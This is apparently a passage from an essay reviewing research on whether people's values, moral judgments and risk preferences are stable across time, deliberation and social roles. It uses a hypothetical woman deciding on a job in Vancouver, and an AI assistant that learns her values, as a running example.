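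Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. The hurried group gave 0.37 percentage points less than the group told to wait, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.60 points less to 1.86 points more. When the laboratories excluded everyone who had broken the time limit, as in the original analysis, the hurried group gave 10.37 points more.

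This larger figure almost certainly comes from how the rule selects people. Only 34% of the hurried players met their deadline, while 93% of the others waited as instructed. Earlier studies had found that people who decide quickly tend to be more generous, so the rule kept the quick, generous players in one group and nearly everyone in the other. At the laboratory in Hungary, for example, the hurried players gave 86% of their money on average, but the 20 of the 101 who met the deadline gave 96%.

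Two thirds of the hurried players took too long, which may weaken the experiment as a test of intuition, but the instructions did change how long people thought. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, hurried players took between 11 and 16 seconds on average, and the other players took between 22 and 34. Roughly doubling the time made no difference to how much people gave. Rand's own analysis of 51 studies, which used several ways of encouraging intuition, did find a positive link with cooperation, so a small effect may exist under some conditions. Such an effect is much too small and unreliable to support the idea that ordinary people are generous by instinct and selfish on reflection.

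### Choosing a poster and giving reasons

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) studied a choice more like most personal choices than moral dilemmas or games with strangers are. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break." Half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other half wrote about their choice of university and career. All of them then rated the posters. At the end, the researchers unexpectedly let each woman choose a poster to take home while nobody was watching.

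Of the 21 women who had not analyzed their reasons, 20 chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. On average 25 days later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, whether it was on the wall, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The women who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others, although they had liked them just as much on the day they chose them.

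Wilson and colleagues think that people often can't say why they like something, so they mention whatever sounds plausible and is easy to put into words. For example, it is easier to say that a cat is funny than to explain the appeal of a Monet. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and their ratings almost perfectly matched the reasons they had written. Once they had the poster at home, the reasons faded, and they went back to their usual way of looking at pictures.

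Earlier experiments had raised the same worry. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had students rate brands of strawberry jam, and found that those who analyzed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters. The poster study uses a better standard, the chooser's own later satisfaction, because disagreeing with an expert about jam is not a mistake.

*The Construction of Preference* reprints the study, but the study's results fit the latent-value view at least as well as the view that preferences are constructed. If the women made up a preference when someone asked, it's hard to see why one made up from reasons should wear off. The explanation requires that they had a lasting way of responding to pictures, which analyzing their reasons temporarily disturbed. The researchers didn't observe this directly, because nobody rated the posters before writing down reasons. They inferred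 the original preference from what the other group chose. Only one woman in that group took a humorous poster, so the researchers also couldn't check whether people who choose such posters are less satisfied later even when they don't write down reasons.

Wilson and colleagues do not criticize reflection in general. They mention evidence that attending to a feeling without explaining it does not disturb people's attitudes in the same way. In their study, the effect of explaining was mostly limited to women who had taken few art courses. They also expect explaining to do no harm when the real reasons for a preference are easy to state, as with a can opener.

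Later work found that asking for reasons can affect moral judgment too, but not as Greene's theory would suggest. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who thought about their reasons paid more attention to moral rules when judging dilemmas. Their sensitivity to consequences did not change, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2025) in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. Perhaps rules are easy to put into words. If so, people who write out reasons before deciding give extra weight to whatever is easy to say, whether that is a duty or a salary.

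### Which judgment has authority?

Greene thinks his research bears on what people should believe. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings, which are quick and usually good enough, and a manual mode for unusual conditions. Bioethics Today's *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics* summarizes his conclusion that people should have less confidence in deontological theories, because the judgments behind them come from automatic reactions. His best evidence is that far more people object to pushing the stranger by hand than to dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch, though hardly anyone who thinks about it believes that using one's own muscles makes a killing worse.

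This argument can give a person reason, by her own standards, to trust deliberation. Suppose Maya's dread of Vancouver is overwhelming when she pictures saying goodbye to her father at the airport, but mild when she pictures three years of Sundays without him. If she notices that her dread is strongest about a goodbye that would last ten minutes, she has a good reason to discount some of it, and she has to deliberate to notice this.

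In a 2014 paper, the philosopher Peter Railton defends intuition by arguing that emotional reactions belong to a learning system that constantly adjusts to experience and can pick up risks and benefits a person couldn't list. He discusses a well-known story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which a brother and sister sleep together once, take precautions and come to no harm. Most people condemn them but struggle to say why, and Haidt concludes that people invent their reasons afterward. Railton replies with a brother and sister who play Russian roulette for fun and survive. Their luck doesn't make what they did acceptable. Similarly, the feeling that the first pair did something wrong could be a response to the risk they took, even if people can't explain it.

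On this view, Maya's dread might reflect something she left off her two sheets of paper, such as how much slower her father's speech has become since the spring. Many people also seem to take feelings seriously. Oktar and Lombrozo found in 2022 that people favor intuition over deliberation when they want a choice to be authentic.

Railton and Greene disagree less than they seem to, because both think how much to trust a reaction depends on what shaped it. Greene most distrusts gut reactions to unfamiliar problems, and Railton's defense of them is strongest when they come from long and varied experience. Maya has had years to learn what her father needs and how she feels when she neglects him. She has never lived in Vancouver, so her excitement about it probably deserves less trust than her worry about leaving.

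Berker objects to how Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer use the psychology. He argues that they either infer that a judgment is bad because it is emotional or automatic, which doesn't follow, or rely on the premise that some feature, such as physical force, is morally irrelevant. That premise is itself a moral judgment, and no brain scan supports it. Berker argues that calling emotional reactions heuristics, quick rules of thumb that are often wrong, doesn't solve the problem, because we can identify a faulty heuristic only where we have an independent way to tell which answers are right. We have one for the price of a ball but not for the footbridge case, where people dispute the right answer.

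Greene (2010) replied to Berker in a work in progress, *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*. He later held that psychology contributes by showing which features people respond to, even if a moral assumption has to supply the rest. This seems right but incomplete. An employer may need an experiment to learn that she marks down applicants with foreign surnames, but the result helps her only because she already thinks surnames don't matter. In the same way, Maya can discount the airport scene only if she judges that a short, vivid goodbye should not decide where she lives. Berker's objection therefore stands. Maya can't determine which answer to follow just by learning that one was quick and the other slow. The title of De Neys (2020), *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, names the opposite assumption.

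### One set of concerns, weighed differently

If fast and slow thinking had separate values, hurrying people should shift their answers in a predictable direction. In the pooled dilemma studies and the 21-laboratory game, it hardly changed their answers. The two-answer experiments suggest this is because people considering the footbridge dilemma seem to feel both the wish to save more lives and the reluctance to kill before they have had time to reason. The evidence favors the view that fast and slow thinking draw on the same set of concerns.

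The routes can still lead to different choices, because each makes some features easier to notice. Writing down reasons favored cats over Monet, and picturing an airport favors Leeds. When one route's influence fades, as it apparently did for the women with the posters, there is a case for treating that influence as an error, and the latent-value view explains the result well. But Maya might favor Vancouver every time she writes her lists and feel drawn to Leeds every time she puts them away. She would then have the same two concerns throughout but no settled way of weighing them, and it would be up to her to decide which weighing to act on. A feed that learned only from her quick clicks, or an adviser who accepted only written reasons, would make that decision for her.

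## How much values and moral judgments change when measured again

Maya gave all her answers within one week, but the firm in Vancouver would employ her for years, and an assistant that learned her values this spring might still be acting on them two years later. Psychologists have asked people the same questions again after a week, a year and twelve years. How stable those people look depends a good deal on which statistic the psychologists report.

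### What a stability figure measures

The most common figure is rank-order stability, which tracks whether people keep their position relative to one another. Researchers score everyone on achievement, say, score them again later, and correlate the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept their place, and 0 means that the first scores are no guide to the second. Many psychologists treat 0.7 as adequate for a questionnaire. To see what it amounts to, pick two people at random and ask whether the one who cared more about achievement the first time still does. If the scores are bell-shaped on both occasions, the chance is

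½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

where *r* is the correlation. For *r* = 0.7 this is 0.5 + 0.247, or about 75%. Guessing would be right half the time, and one pair in four has traded places.

Rank-order correlations measure whether people keep their positions relative to one another on each value, so they can miss changes in the order of values within one person. Suppose that between thirty and forty everyone's score for achievement drops by two points and everyone's score for benevolence rises by one. Both rank-order correlations are 1. But if Maya scored 5 for achievement and 4 for benevolence at thirty, she scores 3 and 5 at forty, and her order has flipped. A correlation can also be low when nobody has changed their mind about which value matters more. If nearly everyone rates benevolence far above power, and the benevolence scores are close together, small changes in those scores will change people's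 ranks and lower the correlation.

Mean-level change is the rise or fall of a group's average, such as the two-point drop in achievement. Profile stability is the correlation between the order of one person's values on one occasion and their order on another. Test-retest agreement, which suits single questions, is how often people give the same answer when asked again.

Profile stability comes closest to what Maya's assistant needs, but it overstates how stable a person's own values are. Most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' profiles look somewhat alike. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026) followed 465 high-school students from age 15 to 18. Average profile stability was 0.66 for the whole profile and 0.45 for the part that was distinctive to each student.

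### Values over two to twelve years

In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) gave 270 people aged 20 to 28 a Schwartz values questionnaire three times over eight years. Rank-order correlations averaged 0.69 across the first four-year gap and 0.77 across the second. For three quarters of the respondents, the correlation between their own earlier and later rankings of the values exceeded 0.45 across the first gap and 0.61 across the second. The group as a whole came to care less about achievement and more about power, other people's welfare, security and tradition.

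In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) repeatedly measured the values of 382 children, starting at age ten. The longest record of individual value profiles after early adulthood is a Dutch panel whose members answered seven times between 2008 and 2020. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) analyzed it in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*.

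| Study | People | Time between measurements | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | 382, from age 10 | 2 years | 0.39 to 0.77, after correction for error |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 465, ages 15 to 18 | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270, ages 20 to 28 | 4 years | averages of 0.69 and 0.77 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599, ages 16 to 84 | 1 to 3 years | average of 0.53 |
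| Leijen and colleagues | the same 1,599 | 12 years | average of 0.44 |

The studies differ too much in method for these figures to show that values become stable at ten, less stable at fifteen and then stable again. The researchers corrected the ten-year-olds' figures for measurement error, and the studies used different questionnaires and different intervals between measurements. The Dutch panel used a list of items written for an older theory and measured stimulation and power with one question each.

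Comparisons within one study are safer, and most show values becoming more stable with age. Daniel and Benish-Weisman, in *Value development during adolescence*, surveyed 520 Israeli teenagers every year for four years and found that the rank-order stability of their values rose. In the Dutch panel, the twelve-year correlation averaged 0.34 for people born after 1979 and 0.47 for those born between 1946 and 1964. Jin (2010), in *Stability and change in values*, pooled earlier longitudinal studies and concluded that stability rises until the later part of emerging adulthood, and that values are more stable than personality traits. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and described their value priorities as highly stable. The exception was women's attachment to security and tradition, which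 was most stable at around fifty and less so afterwards.

Individuals in the Dutch panel also differed in how much their values changed. The median profile stability over twelve years was 0.70, which is the correlation that results when a typical value in a list of nine moves two places, for example from fourth to sixth. A quarter of the panel scored above 0.84, and their order had barely changed. Another quarter scored below 0.47, and a few people's lists had almost reversed. Leijen and colleagues kept only people who answered in all seven years, about a quarter of the original panel. If people whose lives are in upheaval are more likely to stop answering surveys, the real spread is wider.

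People's average values also change with age. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two German panels, one of 1,209 peace activists over 18 years and one of 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. Values of every kind shifted up to about age forty, and status and success became less important relative to the welfare of others, security and tradition. These gradual trends are separate from any changes that migration or a first child may cause in a particular person.

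Changes in a person's values follow a pattern, which is one reason to think they are more than noise. Schwartz arranges values in a circle, in which neighbors such as power and achievement serve similar motives and values on opposite sides conflict. *The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four longitudinal studies, in different countries and with different questionnaires, in which changes within a person followed this circle. When one value gained importance, its neighbors tended to gain a little and others lost. Independent errors in answering would not produce that pattern, but a passing mood might, since someone who feels adventurous on the day of the survey could rate novelty higher and tradition lower.

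According to *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, people rate the values of someone they know well as consistently over three years as that person rates their own. So the stability of self-ratings isn't just people remembering how they like to describe themselves, unless their friends have learned the same description.

### Incoherent profiles and later change

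Some people's values may be more likely to change than others'. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, using 13 samples with a total of 7,126 children and adolescents from six countries. They mapped the ten values so that compatible values were close together, then found the point on the map that best matched each child's ratings. They treated a child's values as more incoherent when the match was worse. For example, a child who rates achievement very highly and power very low is hard to place because those two values are neighbors on the map.

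Children with less coherent value profiles changed more afterwards. The pooled correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on how the researchers measured coherence and change, and 80 of the 88 individual correlations were positive and statistically significant. The link was stronger when the researchers compared a child's profile with the typical pattern in that child's own sample than when they compared it with Schwartz's theoretical circle.

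Daniel and colleagues suggest that people may feel a drive towards coherence, or may absorb the more orderly values of those around them, but they have no direct evidence of a mechanism. Careless answering is another possible explanation, since a child who ticks boxes without much thought will produce an incoherent profile one year and a different one the next. The correlations were indeed smaller for trends across three or more surveys, where one careless answer matters less, than for the difference between two. They did not disappear, so carelessness is probably not the whole explanation.

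The study included no adults, and its definition of incoherence is loose. Maya cares a great deal about achievement and about her father, and these values lie on opposite sides of the circle. So her profile would count as somewhat incoherent, although she could hold both concerns for life without contradicting herself.

### Appetite for risk

Moving to Vancouver is risky, so an assistant might also want to know how much risk Maya is willing to take. Economists usually treat this willingness as one of a person's basic preferences. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, gathered 358 measures of it, with repeated answers from 579,114 people in 33 long-running panels. For some measures, people report how willing they are to take risks, and for others, how often they do risky things such as drinking or gambling.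 For behavioral measures, they choose between lotteries or pump up a simulated balloon that may burst.

The researchers' model separates random error from real change. It estimates reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, and then how quickly the non-random differences change over time. Reliability was 0.61 for stated willingness, 0.60 for reported frequency and only 0.25 for the behavioral tasks. For reported frequency, it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks.

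Self-reports may be more stable than choices in a lottery task because a person who reports being cautious is summing up years of experience, while the task captures a few minutes of behavior. Bagaïni and colleagues add that laboratory tasks are so tightly structured that they may override people's own tendencies. That would shrink the differences between people and leave mostly noise to measure.

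The measures of risk-taking also agree poorly with one another, with an average correlation of 0.17 across all pairs. Questions about willingness to take risks correlated at 0.41 with one another, whereas measures of different types correlated at about 0.1 or less. Measurement error can't account for all of this, because two measures with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 could still correlate at up to √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39, if they captured the same thing. Measures agreed more when they concerned the same area of life, which fits the context-indexed view that someone can be bold on a ski slope and timid with a pension. The gap between what people report and how they bet is harder to explain by context. A researcher who calls Maya "risk-averse" therefore has to specify which measure they used.

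Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, concludes that risk preferences are persistent but not constant, contrary to the standard assumption in economics. She proposes treating a person's risk preference as a distribution, with a fairly stable average and systematic variation around it caused by stress, mood or an economic crisis. On this view, a person's answer on any one occasion is a single draw from that distribution.

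### The same dilemma a week later

Judgments about moral dilemmas are narrower than values or attitudes to risk, because each concerns a single case. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge the same six dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, saving others required killing one person. The six included the footbridge case and one in which a surgeon could cut a patient's artery to supply organs for five other people. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not", and the researchers changed the characters' names between rounds to make the cases harder to recognize.

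Among the 288 people in the first two rounds, the correlation between rounds averaged 0.66. About half the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from should to should not or the reverse. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points. The correlation between the second and third rounds was 0.74, and 12% of ratings crossed the midpoint. In the first week, 46% of people reversed none of their six verdicts, and most of the others reversed one or two.

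How stable a moral judgment appears depends on the measure used. The surgeon case had a lower test-retest correlation than the footbridge case (0.61 against 0.72), but it also had the fewest reversals (8%, against 10% for the footbridge). This is probably because most people firmly reject killing the patient, so their answers differ little from one another, which lowers the correlation.

The researchers looked for signs that people had changed their verdicts after thinking them over, which would be no cause for concern. Considered changes should last, but people who had shifted a rating in the first week were more likely to shift it again in the second. Scores for open-minded thinking didn't predict who changed. Only 16% of people reported changing their mind through reflection or discussion, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the shifts and reversals.

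This makes it unlikely that most of the changes were reasoned, but the tests are rough. People are often wrong about why they changed an answer. The analysis of lasting change also counted further shifts regardless of whether the third answer went back to the first. A person who moves from 5 to 3 and then to 2 has shifted twice but may be growing surer.

### A change of mind or noise

Some researchers hope to build people's moral views into the software that helps allocate scarce kidneys. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people in ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get the only kidney. On controversial pairs, people changed their answer about 10 to 18% of the time on average, but individuals varied widely.

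*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version by many of the same researchers, in which 404 people completed at least three of five sessions. Eight facts described each patient, including years of life gained, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and drinks per day before diagnosis. Each session had sixty pairs of patients, and the same six pairs appeared twice in every session with the layout shuffled.

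Depending on the pair of patients, 6 to 20% of answers differed from the one the same person gave most often. At 20%, two of a person's answers to the same pair, picked at random, would match only about 68% of the time. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored one patient and the eighth favored the other, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly split. They were also less consistent on pairs that were close by their own apparent standards, when they took more facts into account, and when they took longer to answer.

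The researchers then fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, giving a weight to each fact, and compared the models. Some mismatch would appear even if nobody changed, because sixty answers give only rough estimates of eight weights. But the models also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which is better evidence of drift, though the correlation was weak, at −0.12. The drift was concentrated in some people. Among the 153 whose answers and models were both unsteady, a model trained on one session usually predicted answers less well the more questions the person had answered since.

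Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as a judgment that matures with exposure and reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or wandering attention. An AI system should follow only the legitimate changes, but the two kinds can look the same. Many people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about most, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have become bored and started looking only at the children, which would make their earlier answers the better guide.

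Repeating questions within and across sessions helps a little in telling a change of mind from inattention. Someone who has changed their mind should answer a pair the same way twice on Monday and the other way twice on Thursday, while someone who is inattentive should also waver within a session. The published stability score combines changes within and between sessions, so it can't separate these explanations. Even a clean switch between Monday and Thursday might reflect a bad week, and a lasting switch might mean that the person has adopted a shortcut for answering.

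A person may also pick different patients on different days without a lapse of attention or a change of mind, if by their own standards neither patient has the stronger claim and the two claims aren't exactly equal either. All three explanations predict more switching on close cases, which happened in both kidney studies.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone may never settle the matter for an individual, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. That would surely help in some cases, such as when someone says they misread the chart. But the women who wrote down their reasons for choosing a poster ended up less happy with it, and people in the choice-blindness experiments fluently gave reasons for answers they hadn't given.

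### Measurement error

Careless answers lower the correlation between two measurements just as real changes in values do, so error makes people's values look less stable than they are. The usual remedy is to divide the correlation by the questionnaire's reliability, but the result depends on how reliability is estimated. In the Dutch panel, the twelve-year correlation for benevolence was 0.45. On a single day, the five questions about benevolence agreed with one another well enough to give a reliability of 0.78, which raises the correlation to 0.58. But the correlation had already fallen to 0.57 after one year, when few people's values can have changed much. Using 0.57 as the reliability instead raises the twelve-year correlation to 0.79.

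If researchers use the lower figure, they count a passing mood as a change in values, but using the higher one treats any change during the first year as error. They could not settle which to use by writing a better questionnaire, because the choice depends on how long a concern must last to count as one of a person's values. Broad values are moderately stable on either figure, which supports the latent-value view for concerns like benevolence, because researchers find something there again when they repeat the survey.

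Measurement error affects judgments about particular trade-offs more than value scores, because a value score averages several answers and their errors partly cancel out. If four questions measure the same concern, and each would correlate at 0.5 on a retest, their average would correlate at 0.8. Averaging therefore explains part of the difference in stability between broad values and single verdicts, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that responses to their dilemmas were about as stable as responses to published questionnaires of general moral statements. Still, single verdicts change about as much in a week as young adults' value scores do in four years. That is why researchers who build AI simulations of individuals compare the simulations' accuracy with how well people reproduce their own answers two weeks later.

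Averaging could also make the trade-offs look steady. If a friend asked Maya on 40 different mornings, she might choose Vancouver on 22 of them, and on about 22 of 40 the following year. Her rate of choosing Vancouver would be stable, but the assistant could not use it to work out what to write to the firm on Friday.

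## How values vary with a person's social roles

If Maya chooses Vancouver on 22 mornings out of 40, the other 18 answers may not be noise, because she may have woken up thinking about a bridge on the 22 mornings and about her father on the 18. Someone who knew what she was thinking about could then predict her answer, as the context-indexed view holds. Psychologists have tested this idea by asking people about their values separately for each role, and philosophers have asked what could join the roles into the values of one person.

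### Practical identities

In *The Sources of Normativity*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard traces people's reasons for acting to their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. Maya values herself as an engineer, a daughter and a friend. Each identity gives her reasons to act and obligations not to do what it forbids. Korsgaard notes that we can say a psychiatrist doesn't violate her patients' confidence without adding an "ought", because the role already contains one. If doing something would mean Maya was no longer the person she values being, her obligation not to do it is unconditional.

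Korsgaard thinks people cannot avoid having such identities. When they deliberate, it seems to them that they stand apart from their desires and choose between them, so they need a principle for choosing that they regard as their own. She argues that even someone who, like Frankfurt's wanton, follows whichever desire is strongest at the moment is treating that desire as a reason, and so is acting on a principle.

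Most people have what Korsgaard calls a jumble of practical identities. She argues that one identity lies beneath all the others:

1. People can reflect on their desires, so they need reasons to act on them.
2. They get those reasons from some practical identity.
3. Maya could stop being an engineer, but she would still need some practical identity, because she is a human being who reflects.
4. So whenever she treats one of her roles as a source of reasons, she is relying on the importance of her humanity, and she has to value that as well.

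Korsgaard derives morality from this last identity. One objection to step 4 is that a source of value need not itself be valuable, just as a mint need not be money. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't rank Maya's roles. It might rule out being a loyal member of a gang of kidnappers, but being an engineer and being a daughter are both compatible with valuing humanity. Korsgaard accepts this in a footnote, writing that the more fundamental identity does not always trump the others and that she offers no account of how people might negotiate conflicts between them.

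The gap matters because many of the conflicts people care about are not moral. Carlsmith observes in *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard's Ethics* that most decisions, such as what to study or whom to marry, depend on what a person thinks makes a good life, not on their view of moral obligation. Maya's decision is largely of this kind.

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard argues that people's reasons for regarding themselves as one agent are practical, not metaphysical. Having one body to act with unifies a person at a more basic level than a shared identity does, because conflicting motives have to end in one action. Maya, for example, can't both go and stay. But a couple who share a car also have to agree on where to drive, and they may have no joint ranking of destinations until they do. The need to act explains why Maya must decide by Friday, but it doesn't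 show whether she had a ranking before she decided.

### Asking about one role at a time

In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) measured how much values differ between roles, using answers from 4,024 adolescents in Israel and Germany. The adolescents rated how important it was to them to be ambitious, helpful, polite, creative and so on, once as a family member, once as a student and once as an Israeli or a German. Each role had its own page to discourage them from comparing answers.

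Among adolescents from the majority population, ratings of the same value in two roles correlated at 0.21 to 0.60, with averages of 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany. A correlation of 0.47, midway between those averages, means that if one of two teenagers cares more about achievement at home, there is about a 66% chance that the same teenager also cares more about it at school.

Some of this inconsistency is measurement error. The three questions about each value had an average reliability of 0.65, and dividing by that figure raises the correlations to about 0.65 in Israel and 0.80 in Germany. To show that the roles also mattered, Daniel and colleagues cite a pilot study in which 48 adolescents rated their values in each role twice, 24 days apart, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.49. They reason that answers from a single sitting should agree better than answers given weeks apart,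 unless people value different things in different roles. This is plausible, but 48 people are too few for a precise comparison.

Stronger evidence comes from the children of immigrants in Germany, who also rated their values as members of their ethnic group. Among adolescents with roots in Turkey or the former Soviet Union, ratings of conformity and self-direction in this role correlated negatively with ratings of the same values in the other roles, at between −0.23 and −0.41. For example, a girl who, as a Turkish immigrant, stressed obedience more than others did tended to stress it less than they did as a student. Careless answering would weaken a positive correlation but would not make it negative. Daniel and colleagues suggest that these adolescents experience conforming to their ethnic culture as a form of independence from everyone else. In Israel, the corresponding correlations were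 all positive for Arab adolescents and immigrants from the former Soviet Union. So two roles can conflict for some people and not for others, depending on how the surrounding society treats those people.

These correlations compare people with one another. In *Value Consistency across Relational Roles and Basic Psychological Needs Satisfaction*, Russo, Barni and colleagues (2021) instead compared each person's ratings in one role with the same person's ratings in another. They asked 195 Italians aged 18 to 35, most of them women, to rate twelve values as a son or daughter, as a friend and as a partner. Ratings as a friend and as a partner correlated at about 0.74 on average, and ratings as a son or daughter correlated with either of the others at about 0.60.

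Some values varied much more across roles than others. On a scale from 1 to 6, self-discipline averaged 5.1 for people as sons and daughters, 4.8 as partners and 3.5 as friends, while freedom stayed at about 5.4 across roles. Some people were also more consistent than others, with correlations between roles averaging about 0.95 for the most consistent participant and about −0.2 for the least. The typical correlations, like the profile correlations in the repeated surveys, are probably inflated because most people rank values similarly.

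### Is it better to be the same person everywhere?

Many Western psychologists have regarded consistency across roles as a sign of health. If they are right, a person whose values differ by role might have a problem. Russo and colleagues found that people with more consistent values had a clearer sense of who they were and felt that more of their basic psychological needs were met. But the correlation between consistency and met needs was only 0.16, so consistency accounted for less than 3% of the differences between people in how well they felt their needs were met. The researchers measured everything at once, so they can't tell which came first.

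Russo and colleagues also describe research by Daniel and Crabtree, who found that students whose values differed more between roles were less satisfied with their lives, but found this only among heterosexual students. Daniel and Crabtree suggest that gay students may benefit from adapting to each role, because their families, friends and classmates may accept them to different degrees. If so, what a gay student rates as important "as a family member" may partly reflect what is safe at home.

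Personality traits are habitual ways of behaving, such as being talkative or organized. They are not values, but they may also vary with social role, and there is more evidence about them from other cultures. Church, Alvarez and colleagues (2012), in *Self-concept consistency and short-term stability in eight cultures*, had 1,384 students in eight countries rate themselves on 30 traits as they are with close friends, parents, professors, younger relatives and strangers. In seven of the countries, a student's ratings in different roles correlated at between 0.61 and 0.71 on average, compared with 0.43 in Japan. The Japanese students were also more accepting of contradiction and change, which accounted for part of the difference.

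Church and colleagues report that American studies have linked inconsistency across roles to anxiety, depression and low self-esteem. But they also describe work by Tammy English and Serena Chen, who found that European Americans who saw themselves differently in different relationships felt less authentic and had worse relationships, while Asian Americans showed no such link. In both groups, however, people felt less authentic and had worse relationships if they saw themselves differently *within the same relationship* from one occasion to the next. This suggests that being different with one's father than with one's boss may not be harmful in itself, but that being unpredictable with either of them may be.

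American students' inconsistency might also be a symptom of feeling inauthentic in some roles. Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues (1997) found that students' traits varied with how authentic they felt in each role. A student who has to put on an act in one part of life will look inconsistent, and may be unhappy because of the act rather than the inconsistency.

### Bringing one role to mind

In these surveys, the researchers told people which role to answer in. Maya's surroundings prompt her to take on a role when she is at her desk or at dinner, and experimenters have tried to imitate this effect.

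LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk (2010), in *The conflicting choices of alternating selves*, drew people's attention to one of their identities, such as student or family member, or Chinese or American, and then had them make choices. The choices shifted towards the identity the researchers had brought to mind, but only among people who held that identity and identified with it. People were also less satisfied with a choice if a different identity was on their mind when they later evaluated it. No one seems to have published a direct replication, so these results should be treated with caution.

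In 2010 the economists Daniel Benjamin, James Choi and Joshua Strickland reported a similar experiment on patience. Asian American participants were more willing to wait for a larger payment after a questionnaire had drawn their attention to their ethnicity. But drawing attention to gender did not change participants' patience or their willingness to take risks.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested honesty by asking employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with $20 at stake on each toss. Beforehand, some employees answered questions about their work at the bank, and the others answered questions unrelated to work. The second group reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is about what honest people would report. The group asked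 about the bank reported winning 58.2%. The results don't show who lied, but some people in that group almost certainly did.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with other bankers and found that thinking about work did not make them significantly more dishonest. The researchers had approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. The original experimenters replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably the least likely to volunteer.

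That reply is reasonable, but it narrows the original claim. If the effect depends on the bank, then thinking of oneself as a banker has no fixed influence on honesty. The influence would depend on what people have learned to associate with working at a particular place. The first result could also have been a fluke. The two studies don't settle which explanation is right, so they only weakly support the idea that reminding people of a role changes how they act.

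Even if the effect were reliable, it would not show what had changed. Sociologists distinguish the salience of an identity, which is how readily it comes into play, from its importance to the person. Morris (2013), in *Identity Salience and Identity Importance in Identity Theory*, found that the two are separate when people choose how to act. A role, like one of Schwartz's values, can come to mind without having become more important.

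### Steady patterns of change

Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda developed the main psychological theory of how people vary regularly with their situation. In the 1990s, they and a colleague reported on children at a summer camp whom observers had watched for many hours. One child became verbally aggressive mostly when an adult warned him, and another mostly when other children approached him in a friendly way, though the two might be equally aggressive overall. Mischel and Shoda called such patterns *if–then* profiles (*if* an adult warns him, *then* this child lashes out). Many children's profiles stayed much the same across the summer, so the variation was part of what made each child distinctive.

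William Fleeson asked people several times a day how they were behaving at that moment, for example how talkative they were. The typical person went through nearly the whole range, from very quiet to very talkative, within a couple of weeks. But each person's average, and how much they varied around it, hardly changed from one half of the period to the other. Fleeson concluded that a trait is best described as a distribution of momentary states.

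A distribution in Fleeson's sense would show only how often Maya ranks Vancouver first, while an if–then profile would show in which situations she does.

Church and colleagues tested whether such profiles last by repeating their questionnaire after about a month in seven of the eight countries. For each student, they calculated how far the student's rating on a trait was above or below the national average in each of the five roles. The resulting profile shows how a student differs from others, leaving out shared patterns such as being quieter with professors. One Japanese woman was less conscientious than average with her parents and more so with her professors, while one Japanese man showed the opposite pattern. The table gives the average correlations.

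| Country | Different roles, same day | Same role, a month apart | If–then profile, a month apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Australia | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Mexico | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Philippines | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Malaysia | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
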